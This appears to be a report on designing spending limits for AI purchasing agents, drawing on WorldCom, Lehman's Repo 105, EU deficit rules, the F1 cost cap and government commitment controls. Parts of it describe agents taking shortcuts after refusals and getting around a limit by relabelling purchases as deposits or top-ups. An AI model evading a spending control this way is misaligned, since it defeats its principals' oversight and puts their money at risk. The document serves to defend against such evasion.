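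Later work examined loan covenants, which are conditions a borrower must keep meeting. Many covenants set a minimum for a measure of earnings that excludes unusual charges, so they create the same incentive as an analyst's forecast. Yun Fan, Wayne Thomas and Xiaoou Yu reported in 2019 that companies close to breaching such covenants shifted more costs. The evidence that managers shift costs is therefore fairly strong and comes from several methods, but estimates of how much they shift remain rough.

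### WorldCom and Lehman Brothers

Some companies have gone further and changed the totals. WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, paid other operators to use their networks. These payments were operating costs, but from 2001 its staff recorded some of them as assets. Companies deduct the cost of an asset from profit gradually, so WorldCom's profits looked higher. In its 2002 complaint, the SEC said WorldCom had overstated its pre-tax income by about $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797 million for the first quarter of 2002. WorldCom had reported a pre-tax profit of $2.393 billion for 2001, but without the false entries it would have reported a loss of $662 million.

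WorldCom's cash left on the same dates whether the company recorded the payments as expenses or as assets. A limit that counts cash would therefore have included these payments, while one that counts expenses would have missed most of them at first. A limit on expenses needs a rule that nobody may record a payment as an asset without evidence from outside the spending team that the company owns something it can use later.

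Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, used a transaction called Repo 105 to reduce its reported debts. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the securities and the debt both stay on the balance sheet. When Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash, it recorded the transaction as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of the quarter, and soon afterwards it borrowed again to buy the securities back. Anton Valukas, the examiner in the bankruptcy case, reported in 2010 that this had removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman reported that its net assets were 12.1 times its equity, when the true ratio was 13.9.

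Two rules would have prevented this. The first treats any sale of securities with a promise to buy them back as a loan, whatever the securities are worth. In 2011, American standard-setters removed the test that Lehman had relied on. The second rule measures debt throughout the quarter instead of on its last day. An agent's spending limit needs this rule too if it counts deposits by their month-end balance. A $5,000 deposit that comes back on the 31st and goes out again on the 1st would never be counted, although the supplier holds the money almost all the time. Using the highest balance during the month would include it.

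### Deficit limits in Europe

A limit on government deficits resembles a spending limit more than an earnings target does, because it sets a maximum and has consequences for going over it. *Good, bad or ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2004) models a government under such a rule. The rule applies to the measured deficit, which can differ from the true one because the government has some room for creative accounting. The chance of detection depends on how much the government hides and how transparent its budget is. The government hides more when obeying the rule would do more economic damage, as in a recession, and less when the consequences of being caught would be worse.

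von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, tested this on the European Union, whose rules limit annual deficits to 3% of GDP. They use a simplified version of the model. Let B be the amount that the government wants to borrow, D the deficit that it reports and H the borrowing that it hides. If k measures the cost of borrowing less than it wants, c measures the cost of hiding, and both costs rise with the square of the amount, the government minimizes k(B − D − H)² + cH². The solution is

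H = k(B − D) / (k + c)

A government that wants to borrow 5% of GDP but reports 3% has a gap of two percentage points. It hides one point if k and c are equal, and both if hiding has no downside. Milesi-Ferretti's model suggests that the best rule is likely to be stricter when governments can use creative accounting. A team could also set a lower limit to allow for spending it cannot count, but this would widen the gap that the agent has a reason to fill with such spending.

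Hidden borrowing can be detected because it makes debt grow by more than the deficit. Economists call the difference a stock-flow adjustment. For example, a government might borrow €1 billion and give it to a loss-making railway. The debt rises whether the government records the payment as a grant or as a purchase of shares, but only a grant raises the deficit. European rules require governments to record a grant when the money covers recurring losses, but von Hagen and Wolff note that compliance is very hard to check. A limit on the growth of debt would count the payment however it was recorded.

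By 2003, debt in most of the 15 countries that then belonged to the EU had grown by more than their deficits could explain. In Greece the excess was 43% of GDP, and in Germany it was 15%. Some of the excess had innocent causes, as in Finland, where it was largest, at 64%, mainly because the country had used budget surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt.

The change over time is therefore more informative than the totals. Before 1998, when the EU's Stability and Growth Pact became binding, deficits and stock-flow adjustments had almost no correlation (−0.03). From 1998 to 2003 the correlation was −0.53, so countries with larger adjustments tended to report smaller deficits. In a regression that controlled for other influences, each extra percentage point of adjustment went with a deficit about 0.25 points lower. The deficit was 0.62 points lower per point of adjustment in country-years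 with a deficit and debt growth above 3% of GDP, where the limit was likely to constrain countries, and there was no significant effect below that threshold. As Milesi-Ferretti's model predicts, the link was strongest for the part of the deficit that comes from recessions.

The results hardly changed when von Hagen and Wolff left out Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg, which had bought assets, or Greece, which had reported unreliable figures. But the data covered only six years under the pact, and all 15 countries came under it at the same time, so something else that happened around 1998 could partly explain the results.

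Von Hagen and Wolff also summarize research on American states, where limits led to similar substitution. Some states with debt limits borrowed more through public authorities that the limits did not cover, and in others the borrowing moved to local governments. This resembles an agent moving money to a sub-agent's wallet. A limit on the combined borrowing of the state, its public authorities and its local governments would have covered both cases.

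A recent dispute in Germany concerns money that moved under correct labels. The German constitution limits borrowing for the core federal budget. In 2025 parliament created a separate infrastructure fund, which, according to the German Federal Ministry of Finance, may borrow €500 billion for investments on top of those in the core budget. Clean Energy Wire reports that the ifo research institute calculated that the fund made about €24.3 billion available in 2025 but investment rose by only €1.3 billion, because the government had moved planned investments from the core budget into the fund. *German infrastructure fund failed to spur extra investment, institutes say* (Martinez, 2026) gives the diverted share as 95% according to ifo and 86% according to another institute, IW. The German Federal Government's *Extra investment in Germany's future* (2026) gives a more favourable figure, an increase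 in investment of more than €12 billion, to about €87 billion, so the size of the shift depends partly on what each side counts.

A road is infrastructure whichever budget pays for it, so an auditor who checked the labels would find no error. The remedy is to require a minimum investment from the core budget before the fund can pay for more. Germany requires 10% of its core budget to go to investment. But INSM, a German campaign group, reports that ifo found the government met this quota only by reclassifying €4.2 billion of road and rail construction as relevant to defence, which has its own exemption from the borrowing limit. If the spender classifies its own spending, it can use reclassification to get around the minimum as well as the limit the minimum protects.

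### The Formula One cost cap

Formula One has limited its teams' annual spending since 2021. The cap covers costs that affect the car's performance but not others, such as marketing, drivers' salaries and the pay of the three best-paid staff, as Barretto (2026) explains in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*. Each team prepares its own accounts under these rules, and the sport's governing body, the FIA, reviews them.

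In the first review, the FIA found that Red Bull Racing had broken the cap. According to the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022), Red Bull reported relevant costs of £114.293 million, which was £3.743 million under the cap of £118.036 million. But it had wrongly excluded or adjusted costs of £5.607 million. Adding these back brought the total to £119.9 million, which was £1.864 million, or 1.6%, over the cap.

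The agreement lists 13 errors. Red Bull had excluded too much for catering, and had made mistakes over bonuses, social security contributions, apprenticeship levies, travel, maintenance and its use of parts from inventory. It had also subtracted the costs of some work outside Formula One twice. The same error can occur in an agent's ledger if a refund is recorded both when the seller promises it and when the money arrives. Each deduction should therefore refer to a particular cost in the total, and the ledger should accept only one deduction for that cost.

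At least one mistake went against Red Bull. The team had not correctly treated a tax credit worth £1,431,348. If it had, the overspend would have been only £432,652, or 0.37%. The FIA still fined Red Bull $7 million and cut its allowance for aerodynamic testing by 10% for a year. The FIA (2022) stated that there was no evidence of bad faith, dishonesty or deliberate concealment. As far as the reviewers could tell, nobody intended this large-scale reclassification.

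Teams then seemed to learn the rules. Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* reports that all ten teams complied in the 2022 and 2023 reviews. But similar errors appeared in the review of 2025 spending, which the FIA finished in November 2026. Williams exceeded the cap by £627,000, or 0.48%, after leaving out the administrative costs of changing its company structure, according to Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* (2026). Alpine stayed under the cap but reported several exclusions incorrectly. Coop's *Alpine reveal cause of F1 cost cap breach as FIA sanction issued* (2026) gives the team's list of errors, which includes bonuses, inventories and work outside Formula One. All three had also caused trouble for Red Bull. Alpine said that some exclusions were open to interpretation.

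The number of exclusions may be part of the problem. Federico Lodi, the FIA's director of financial regulations for single-seater racing, told RacingNews365 that the rules had ended up with 20 to 25, although the FIA would have preferred five or six. Each exclusion is a class with weight zero, and people can get its boundary wrong.

The FIA has also spent years on a gap in its cost cap that involves staff rather than invoices. Several teams have divisions that work on other projects, such as yachts, and rivals suspected that engineers on those payrolls were helping with the racing cars, though nobody proved it. Noble (2026), in *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation*, describes the FIA's responses. In 2023 it required teams to count the full cost of any intellectual property that came from another division. Teams could still count only the share of a salary that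 matched the time someone spent on Formula One, and they supplied that figure themselves. After a later change, they now must count the whole salary of anyone who contributes at all.

Even this did not satisfy the FIA, because an engineer could still advise a colleague at the next desk without either of them recording it. From 2027, teams must keep the two groups in separate offices and on separate computer systems. They must also keep electronic records of who enters each area, and retain them for three years. Each step relies less than the one before on the team's own description of the work. Separating the groups is expensive, and several teams resisted it. A company can usually separate an agent's accounts more cheaply, because it only has to withhold the credentials for accounts the agent does not need.

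### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents seem likely to reclassify more transactions when they are about to exceed a limit. Companies appeared to do this more when they just reached a forecast, and European governments did so when their borrowing would otherwise have exceeded 3% of GDP. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* similarly took far more shortcuts when the approved route failed. How a purchasing agent behaves when it spends $4,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit is therefore little evidence of what it would do at $9,900, and the months close to the limit deserve the most attention in an audit.

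AI agents will probably also make honest mistakes about which spending counts toward a limit. Professional accountants at Red Bull, Williams and Alpine misread exclusions in rules they had every reason to study. An agent may know the rules better than a person does, but it cannot resolve ambiguities in them.

The rates do not apply to AI agents. McVay's 2.2% describes managers who had salaries, shares and reputations at stake and could face lawsuits or prison. In the formula for hidden borrowing, these penalties are part of c. They reduce hiding but do not eliminate it. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, committed fraud despite them and received a 25-year prison sentence. An agent has no career to protect, and a court cannot fine or imprison it. Its developer or principal may be liable, but that affects the agent's choices only through its training, its instructions and the controls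 around it.

This does not mean that agents will hide more, because they also lack most of the reasons people have for hiding costs, such as a bonus or a rising share price. An agent's equivalent of k is how strongly it tends to finish the task after a refusal, and this appeared to vary greatly between the models in *Instrumental Choices*. The result depends on the ratio of k to c, and nobody has measured either for a purchasing agent, so the human figures can't provide an estimate.

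Human institutions also rely heavily on checks after the event. The FIA's review of 2025 spending took eight months, which is tolerable when the team will still be racing next season and can be penalised then. An agent can make hundreds of payments in an hour, and a later penalty neither recovers the money nor deters the agent. Checks on an agent therefore have to classify each payment before the agent sends it. The agent's principal also has to consider that copies of the same model may behave alike. If one copy finds that supplier credits do not count towards the limit, others with the same instructions may find this in the same week, whereas a manager who discovers a trick has some reason to keep it quiet.

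However, a principal can keep better records of an AI agent than of a human organization. McVay could see only published totals, so she had to infer shifting from a statistical model, and auditors of human organizations usually examine a sample of transactions. Software can log every request an agent makes and any refusal that came before it, and compare each payment with the seller's invoice. A team could then see that the agent made a $3,000 top-up two minutes after it was refused a $3,000 purchase from the same supplier. The log does not establish why the agent did this, and the agent's own explanation may be false. But the team can also run the same agent again from the same starting point with deposits counted this time, which is impossible with a finance ministry.

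## Choosing the amount that the limit counts

A spending limit can count the expenses in the team's books, the cash that has left its accounts, or the commitments the agent has made. Expenses are useful for working out what a month's research cost, but they make a weak limit, as the twenty prepaid subscriptions showed.

### One month under three measures

In June, the research team's agent uses and pays for $7,000 of cloud computing. It pays $6,000 for a one-year subscription, of which the team uses $500 in the first month. It puts $3,000 into escrow for custom equipment and leaves a refundable deposit of $2,000 with a conference venue. A seller refunds $1,500 for a purchase from May. The agent transfers $2,500 to a sub-agent, which spends $2,000 of it with outside suppliers. The agent also signs an order for $4,000 of laboratory supplies, with the bill due in July.

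| Item | Expense in the agent's ledger | Cash paid to outsiders | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Yearly subscription | $500 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Escrow | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Refundable deposit | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Refund of a May purchase | −$1,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Transfer to the sub-agent | $0 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Signed order, unpaid | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
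| **Total** | **$6,000** | **$20,000** | **$24,500** |
| **Headroom under a $10,000 limit** | **$4,000** | **−$10,000** | **−$14,500** |

The agent's ledger therefore shows $4,000 left to spend in a month when $20,000 has gone to outsiders. The commitments column adds the unpaid order and the $500 that the sub-agent can still spend.

Every entry in the expense column is correct. Part of the gap comes from timing, since the escrow, the deposit and the unused subscription still count as things the team owns. Another part comes from the sub-agent's purchases, which are missing from this ledger. Adding them would raise the expense by at most $2,000, to $8,000, so an expense limit would still have allowed everything in the table.

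Switching from expenses to cash closes $14,000 of the $18,500 gap between the first and last columns, and switching from cash to commitments closes the other $4,500. The proportions depend on how a team buys. A team that orders mostly on 30-day invoices could commit its whole limit several times over before paying any cash.

A limit on commitments would have blocked some of these transactions. If the team had set aside $7,000 for computing on 1 June, the remaining $3,000 would have covered the escrow payment, the deposit or the sub-agent's budget, but only one of them. The subscription and the supplies order would each have needed someone to approve more money.

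### The headroom formula

For a limit on commitments, the calculation is:

headroom = limit − settled payments − open commitments

An open commitment is one the team has not yet paid. For June, the formula gives $10,000 − $20,000 − $4,500 = −$14,500. The formula is the weighted sum introduced at the start, with a weight of 1 on every outgoing class, so the agent gains nothing by relabelling a purchase as a deposit.

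When the team pays the $4,000 bill, the amount moves from open commitments to settled payments and the headroom stays the same. If the ledger doesn't link the payment to the order, it counts the $4,000 twice. The link also shows which month's limit applies. The order counted against June's limit, so the July payment should not count against July's.

The amount to count for a long contract depends on when the team can cancel. If the agent signs up for a service at $1,000 a month and the team cannot cancel for a year, the commitment is $12,000, which is more than the monthly limit. If the team can cancel with one month's notice, it is bound to pay only $1,000 at a time. The ledger can then count $1,000, as long as it makes a new reservation whenever the contract renews.

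### Reserving before paying

The limit holds only if the software counts a payment before the agent makes it. The software works out the most the purchase could cost and compares this with the headroom. If the amount fits, the software adds it to open commitments as a reservation and then lets the agent pay. When the final charge arrives, the software removes the reservation and adds the charge to settled payments. For the hotel booking described earlier, it would reserve $1,100, replace this with the final charge of $960, and return $140 to the headroom.

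Replacing a reservation r with a final charge c changes the headroom by r − c. If the software never accepts a reservation larger than the headroom, and no charge is larger than its reservation, settled payments and open commitments together cannot exceed the limit. A hotel bill of $1,250 would exceed its reservation and could push the total over the limit. The reservation should therefore include taxes, delivery, and any extras or currency changes that the terms allow, and the card or account should decline any charge above that amount.

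The software also has to check the headroom and make the reservation in a single step. Khan tested what happens otherwise by giving three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one call to a language model, costing 23 units. Without reservations, all three checked the budget before any of them had recorded a cost, and together they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. When the software locked the budget during each check and reserved 31 units per call, the sub-agents never overspent. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the failure works but not how often it happens in practice.

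Even counting a cost immediately after the payment can let an agent exceed its limit. Khan tested five existing tools on a task in which an agent keeps retrying, and spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs with each tool. Some of the tools limited steps instead of money, and those that tracked money checked the total only after a call had returned. With Khan's own library, which reserves the money before a call, spending stayed within the cap in all 30 runs and in another 160 runs with more variation in the model's output.

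Some commercial documentation for agent payments recommends the same procedure. Avery SDK's *Agent Spend Controls*, a guide to a software kit for x402 payments, warns that the kit caps each payment but not the number of payments an agent makes. It tells developers to keep a separate budget ledger in which they reserve an amount, then commit or refund it.

The software needs good evidence before it releases a reservation. An error message may mean only that the reply was lost, as in Zhu and Wang's example of three payments on a budget of two. Khan's library keeps the whole reservation in the count when a call fails. The charge that the supplier reports can also be wrong. In a simulation where the supplier reported half of its true charges, Khan's library released too much of each reservation, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. Every session went over when the supplier reported a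 fifth. For larger purchases, a team can avoid this by keeping the reservation until an invoice or bank statement confirms the charge.

### Gross and net counting

A gross count includes every outgoing payment in full, while a net count subtracts money that comes back. In June, the team paid outsiders $20,000 gross, or $18,500 net after the refund.

Under net counting, the May refund would raise what the agent can spend in June from $10,000 to $11,500. The team is no worse off over the two months, because it has its $1,500 back. But a monthly limit is also supposed to restrict how much the agent can do before someone reviews it, and a refund for an old purchase shouldn't let it do more in June. Gross counting avoids this, but if the agent returns a faulty item and buys a replacement, both purchases count against the limit.

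Gross and net counts differ most when money repeatedly goes out and comes back. Suppose the agent pays a supplier a $2,000 deposit five times in a month and gets each one back before paying the next. A gross count reaches $10,000 and blocks all other purchases, even though the supplier never held more than $2,000. A net count ends at zero, which does not reflect the five chances the supplier had to keep the money.

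Neither count restricts what builds up from month to month, because the limit resets each month while earlier deposits stay with suppliers. An agent that leaves $2,500 of new deposits with suppliers every month uses only a quarter of a $10,000 limit, but after a year the suppliers hold $30,000. A team can prevent this by adding a second limit, on the total money outstanding at any one time. Money is outstanding if the team has paid it out and has neither received what it paid for nor got the money back. At the end of June, $10,500 would be outstanding: $5,500 of unused subscription, $3,000 in escrow and the $2,000 deposit. A second limit of $5,000 would have blocked the subscription payment, and would have stopped the monthly deposits after two months.

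The US federal debt limit has this form. The version in the U.S. Code (2010) caps the amount of government debt "outstanding at one time", so the government can repay one loan and take out another of the same size without using up any more of the limit. An agent's second limit should also be net, so that a returned deposit makes room for another. It has to apply at every moment, not only at the end of the month, for the same reason as with Lehman's repos.

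A gross monthly limit combined with a net limit on outstanding money is a sensible starting point for most teams. The monthly limit restricts how quickly the agent can commit the team's money, and the net limit restricts how much the team could lose if suppliers fail to deliver or repay. If a $10,000 monthly limit resets each calendar month, the agent can commit $10,000 on 30 June and another $10,000 on 1 July. Counting the previous 30 days instead prevents this.

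### How governments count commitments

Governments have long limited commitments as well as cash. The Antideficiency Act, in the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title, forbids federal officials to make "an expenditure or obligation" larger than the amount available. An obligation is the federal term for a commitment. Federal Spending Transparency's *Element*, a page of official data definitions, describes it as a legally binding agreement that will lead to payments, now or later. An agency incurs an obligation when it places an order, signs a contract, awards a grant or has to pay another government account.

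The definition covers some payments that may never happen. According to a glossary from the Government Accountability Office (GAO 2005), which audits federal spending for Congress, an obligation includes a legal duty that could become a debt through actions by the other party that are beyond the government's control. Escrow is similar because once the agent has agreed to the conditions, the seller can earn the $3,000 by delivering. The ledger should therefore count the amount from the day of the agreement.

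GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) explains that when Congress gives an agency a budget, it usually grants legal authority to take on and pay obligations up to a certain amount, rather than setting cash aside. Sometimes Congress lets an agency sign contracts before providing the money for them. GAO notes that Congress then has little practical choice but to provide it, because the contracts bind the government and the supplier could probably win a lawsuit. Similarly, a limit that blocks the July payment for the team's $4,000 order doesn't protect the team if it already owes the money.

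Federal budgets also have limits for shorter periods. The White House budget office divides the money into apportionments, usually one for each quarter, and each apportionment limits the obligations an agency may take on (GAO, 2005). An AI agent's monthly limit within an annual budget is similar.

Even a rule about obligations depends on what counts as paying. For example, a few federal statutes let the government acquire land or mineral rights in exchange for credits, which the seller can use to reduce what it owes the government in other transactions. GAO explains that the agency needs no funds to cover the price because it pays no cash. The government still gives up money, since it collects less later. An AI agent could similarly obtain goods for its principal by accepting a lower price for the principal's services. A ledger can cover such deals by counting any reduction in what others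 owe the principal as a payment of the same amount.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2007) recommends that governments use commitment controls, which limit spending when a government takes on an obligation rather than when it pays. The aim is to keep spending under its ceiling and prevent unpaid bills from piling up. Every commitment must fit within the approved ceiling, and every payment needs an approved commitment. Staff should review open commitments and unpaid bills regularly, preferably monthly. The IMF also notes that a government with cash-based accounts needs additional records for commitments. A team that keeps cash accounts could use a register of open orders for this.

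Several countries apply the control before anyone signs a contract. Ghana's Ministry of Finance, in its *2025 Budget Implementation Instruction*, allows procurement approval only for purchase orders with an approved budget, and requires the head of internal audit to certify a checklist before a contract is signed. Kenya's County Toolkit tells county governments to confirm that funds are available before making purchase commitments.

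The right period for a commitment limit depends on how easily the organisation can raise cash. PEFA, an international programme for assessing public finances, covers this in *Dimension 25.2. Effectiveness of expenditure commitment controls*. Governments that can borrow easily may need to check commitments only against the annual budget, while others may need limits for much shorter periods, based on the cash they have. A small team with little in the bank is more like the second group, so its agent's limit should take account of its bank balance as well as its budget.

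### Where government controls have failed

Organisations do not always follow their own rules about commitments. Pattanayak and Saxena (2016) reported that more than two-thirds of the low- and middle-income countries assessed by PEFA had weak control over spending. Countries with weak control also tended to have more overdue bills, though poor countries may have both problems for other reasons. The IMF has called the build-up of overdue government bills one of the most common problems in public finance.

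US agencies have stronger rules and still break them. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarises nine violations that agencies reported. The information is unaudited and omits violations that nobody noticed or reported, so the total is a poor guide to how often the rules fail. The individual cases are more useful because they show where the control failed.

The computer system that the Army National Guard used to monitor bonus payments broke down and was offline for much of 2021 and 2022. State units kept promising bonuses and exceeded the budget by $60 million in the first year and $42 million in the second. Each overrun was less than 1% of the budget, but a limit is supposed to hold exactly. An agent's payment software should reject new commitments whenever it cannot reach the ledger.

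At the Board of Veterans Appeals, three payments of back pay totalling $372,876 went out before anyone checked whether funds were available. Legal orders had created these debts, so there was no purchase order to trigger a check. An agent's principal can face similar charges, such as late fees, cancellation penalties and automatic renewals. The Board now sets aside $1 million at the end of each year for such cases, and a team could hold back part of its agent's limit for the same purpose.

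In the last week of the 2019 fiscal year, the Export-Import Bank approved a $5 billion loan for a gas project in Mozambique that it had planned to approve the following year. The bank had enough money in total, but its apportionment for the period was too small, and it reported a violation of $4.884 billion. The June order has the same problem on a much smaller scale. The date of a commitment determines which period's limit it counts against, so moving a signature by a few days can break one limit and leave another unused.

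The Department of Agriculture's violation concerned incoming money. Over seven fiscal years, the department took on $951 million of obligations against receipts and expected reimbursements without first obtaining the required apportionment. Adding an expected refund to the amount an agent can still spend would be a similar mistake. The team should decide in advance which incoming money the agent may spend again, and the ledger should count that money only after it arrives.

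In these four cases, the check was offline, came too late, or used an amount or a period that nobody had authorised. None of the nine summaries describes a case in which the principle of counting obligations failed.

### What reservations cost

Reserved money can't be spent on anything else, so if the reservation is too large, the software will refuse purchases that the team could afford. Khan measured this for calls to language models, whose price depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Nobody knows the length of the reply in advance. The default method estimates the tokens from the length of the request, doubles the estimate for safety, and allows for the longest permitted reply.

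Khan describes the default as reserving 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.20 times the cost and the median was 2.51 times, so a minority of very large reservations raised the mean. A method that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.11. Counting the tokens exactly before each call reduced the reservation to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. This delay hardly affects an agent that books a hotel, but it adds up for one that makes thousands of small calls.

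The safety margin ties up money that the agent may not spend, but some requests need it. On some requests with complicated tool descriptions, the true count was 1.88 times the unadjusted estimate, so a smaller margin could have let a charge exceed its reservation. On a simpler task, Khan found no overspending in 75 runs with margins from 1 to 3, and raising the margin across that range cut the share of reserved money that the agent spent from 60% to 30%. A team can therefore reserve much less money by setting separate margins for different kinds of purchase.

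Khan describes a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of $0.50 each. The sessions cost $500, but the default method reserves $3,000. If the company has to pay in advance, it needs the full $3,000 in its account. If the provider bills it afterwards, the reservation uses up headroom but no cash.

In a trial with a $0.05 cap, the software served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, after spending $0.0404. The served tasks cost about $0.0018 each, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for roughly five more. The other 13 refusals were correct, because all 40 tasks would have cost about $0.073. The five unnecessary refusals came at the end, when the remaining budget was smaller than one reservation. An agent that makes its purchases one at a time wastes at most about one reservation. Simultaneous purchases waste more, because each holds its own reservation. In the earlier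 test with three sub-agents, the software allowed only one call, although two would have fitted within the budget.

These figures apply to services whose price depends on use. For a purchase with a fixed price, the reservation can equal the price, and even the hotel's $1,100 was just 1.15 times the final bill. The problem is worse with models that write long hidden reasoning before they answer, because the provider charges for text that the usual limit on reply length does not cover. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the cost for such models and recommends relying mainly on the provider's cap on reasoning. For cloud computing, the team can reserve $500 at a time and have the provider stop the service when that amount runs out. This leaves more of the limit available for other purchases, but those purchases may use up the money the agent needs for computing later in the month.

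Unnecessary refusals may also make an agent less safe, because they resemble the blocked route that led to more shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. A quick way to request more money should help, as should a small reserve for finishing cleanly. Bhardwaj and colleagues hold back part of each agent's budget so that an agent that reaches its ceiling can still leave a written handoff.

### When a cash limit is good enough

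A cash limit is simpler and works well if the agent pays the full price when it orders. The agent must be unable to buy on credit, sign contracts or accept automatic renewals, and the final charge must be unable to exceed the amount the agent approved. The limit also has to count every payment to an outsider, including deposits, escrow and prepayments. If several payments can happen at once, the software still needs to reserve each amount between the check and the payment. A prepaid card with $10,000 on it and no overdraft comes close to meeting these conditions if the agent has no other way to pay and the card doesn't reload automatically.

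The control can be simple. When Khan tested a single agent, a four-line counter kept spending within the cap as reliably as the full library, because it used the same estimates and reserved the money first. If the agent buys from only one provider, Khan considers a cap enforced by the provider stronger than anything the customer can run, because the customer's software cannot bypass it. Such a cap does not cover purchases from anyone else.

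A team that cannot yet track commitments can still switch from expenses to gross cash and forbid the agent to order on credit. In the June example, this would have ruled out the $4,000 order, and cash and commitments would have differed only by the sub-agent's unspent $500. Card holds would be the main remaining problem, so a team that allows hotel bookings needs to count the holds as well.

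## Writing the rules for deposits, escrow, prepayments and refunds

A monthly limit and a limit on outstanding money both need a date when each payment starts to count. The limit on outstanding money also needs a date when the payment stops counting. Financial accounts often give the wrong dates for these limits because they are designed to show what the team owns and what its work has cost.

The US government deals with this by keeping two sets of accounts. GAO's *Appropriation Accounting* (1995) explains that federal agencies use budgetary accounts to track how they carry out their budgets, and proprietary accounts to track assets, liabilities, revenues and expenses. The two sets are linked, but each balances on its own. A team can do the same by keeping a separate ledger for the agent's spending limit and leaving its financial accounts as they are.

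### Deposits and holds

In financial accounts, a refundable deposit is an asset because the team has a claim to get the money back. The IFRS Foundation's *Deposits relating to taxes other than income tax* describes a less obvious case under international accounting standards. A company disputes a tax bill and expects to win, but deposits the disputed amount with the tax authority to avoid possible penalties. The authority will eventually return the money or use it to settle the bill. The company benefits either way, which is a good reason to record the deposit as an asset instead of an expense. The same reasoning applies to the team's $2,000 deposit with the conference venue, which the venue will either return or use to pay for damage.

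An asset can stay on the books at full value even when the money is at serious risk. FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 1* (1993), which applies to US federal agencies, requires an agency to record a loss on a claim when it is more likely than not that the agency won't collect the full amount. If there is a 40% chance that the venue will keep the whole deposit, the expected loss is $800, but an accountant applying this test would record no loss.

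The full $2,000 deposit should count against the limit when the agent pays it, because from then on the venue decides whether to return it. Counting only the expected loss would be accurate on average, but it would let the agent put far more money at risk than the limit. If venues kept 5% of deposits on average, a $10,000 limit would permit $200,000 of deposits, and a single dishonest or bankrupt venue could keep far more than the average.

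The deposit stops being outstanding when the money is back in the team's account, which may be weeks after the venue says it has approved the return. If the venue sends back $1,700 and keeps $300 for a broken projector, nothing is outstanding. The $300 becomes an ordinary cost but needs no new entry in the monthly count, which already includes it. If the venue charges $5,000 for the room and takes the $2,000 deposit off the bill, the ledger should link the deposit to the bill and count $5,000 in total, not $7,000.

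A lost deposit should remain outstanding until a person writes it off. Otherwise, an agent with a $5,000 limit on outstanding money could lose $5,000 to unreliable suppliers, have the software clear the loss, and immediately deposit another $5,000.

Holds cause a different problem because financial accounts usually have no entry for them. A hold is neither a cost nor a payment, but the team can't use the blocked money. The software therefore has to count the reserved amount toward the limit and correct it later. Federal budgets work in much the same way. GAO explains that when an agency pays less than it obligated, the difference goes back to the available balance, and when it pays more, the balance falls. Likewise, if a hotel bill comes to $1,250 against a $1,100 reservation, the software should add $150 to the count, even if this takes the total over the limit. It can then refuse further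 purchases until someone has looked at the overrun.

A hold can also expire before the hotel submits its charge, especially if the agent books weeks ahead. The bank will then show $1,100 more in available funds, but the team still has to pay for the room. Software that calculates the agent's remaining budget from the bank's available balance would let the agent spend the same money twice. The software should therefore tie the budget reservation to the booking, and keep it until the hotel confirms a cancellation or the final charge arrives. If the hotel replaces an expired hold, the software should count the old and new holds once, because they belong to the same booking.

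It is not always clear which charge is final. The hotel might charge $960 at checkout and add $60 for parking two days later. If the software has already released the unused $140, the agent may have spent it. Keeping the $140 reserved until the hotel's deadline for late charges avoids this, but the agent can't use the money for a few more days.

Deposits tie up much larger amounts. An agent that arranges three conferences, each with a $2,000 deposit, uses $6,000 of its monthly limit and would exceed a $5,000 limit on outstanding money, even though the team expects to get it all back. A team that often pays deposits can set a separate allowance for them, say $4,000 a month, and raise the limit on outstanding money by the same amount. This raises the most the agent can pay out in a month to $14,000, which is still a fixed amount.

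### Escrow

Even a record of cash can omit a payment into escrow. FASB's *Statement of Cash Flows*, which American companies follow, covers restricted cash, meaning money that a company owns but may use only for certain purposes. Such cash may be in escrow, as FASAB notes in its standard for federal agencies. Under FASB's rules, a company does not report transfers between its ordinary cash and its restricted cash as cash flows, but it does report payments from restricted cash to third parties, as the accounting firm PwC explains. If a company treats its escrow balance as restricted cash, its cash flow statement will therefore omit the payment into escrow and include only the release to the seller.

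This is reasonable for investors, who want to know how much the company has paid to others. FASB gives the example of a company whose insurer required it to set aside $225 for injured workers' claims. The company later paid $100 of claims from that money. Only the $100 went to a third party, but the company lost free use of all $225 when it set the money aside.

A spending limit should count the full amount placed in escrow, plus the escrow agent's fee, from the day the team can no longer cancel on its own. That is usually the day it funds the escrow, or the day of signing if the contract already binds the team. Suppose an AI agent funds ten escrow accounts with $3,000 each. If the ledger records spending only when the money is released, counted spending stays at zero until the first seller delivers. By then the team may owe all $30,000 without the AI agent having made another decision.

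Money can be tied up without leaving the team's own bank account. *Demand Deposits with Restrictions on Use* (IFRS Interpretations Committee, 2022) describes a company that has promised a third party to keep a certain amount in a separate account and use it only for agreed purposes. The bank would pay out the money on demand, but using it for anything else would breach the contract. The committee concluded that the money is still cash. A spending limit should treat the promise as a commitment and count it in full from the day the agent makes it, because the team is no longer free to spend the money on something else.

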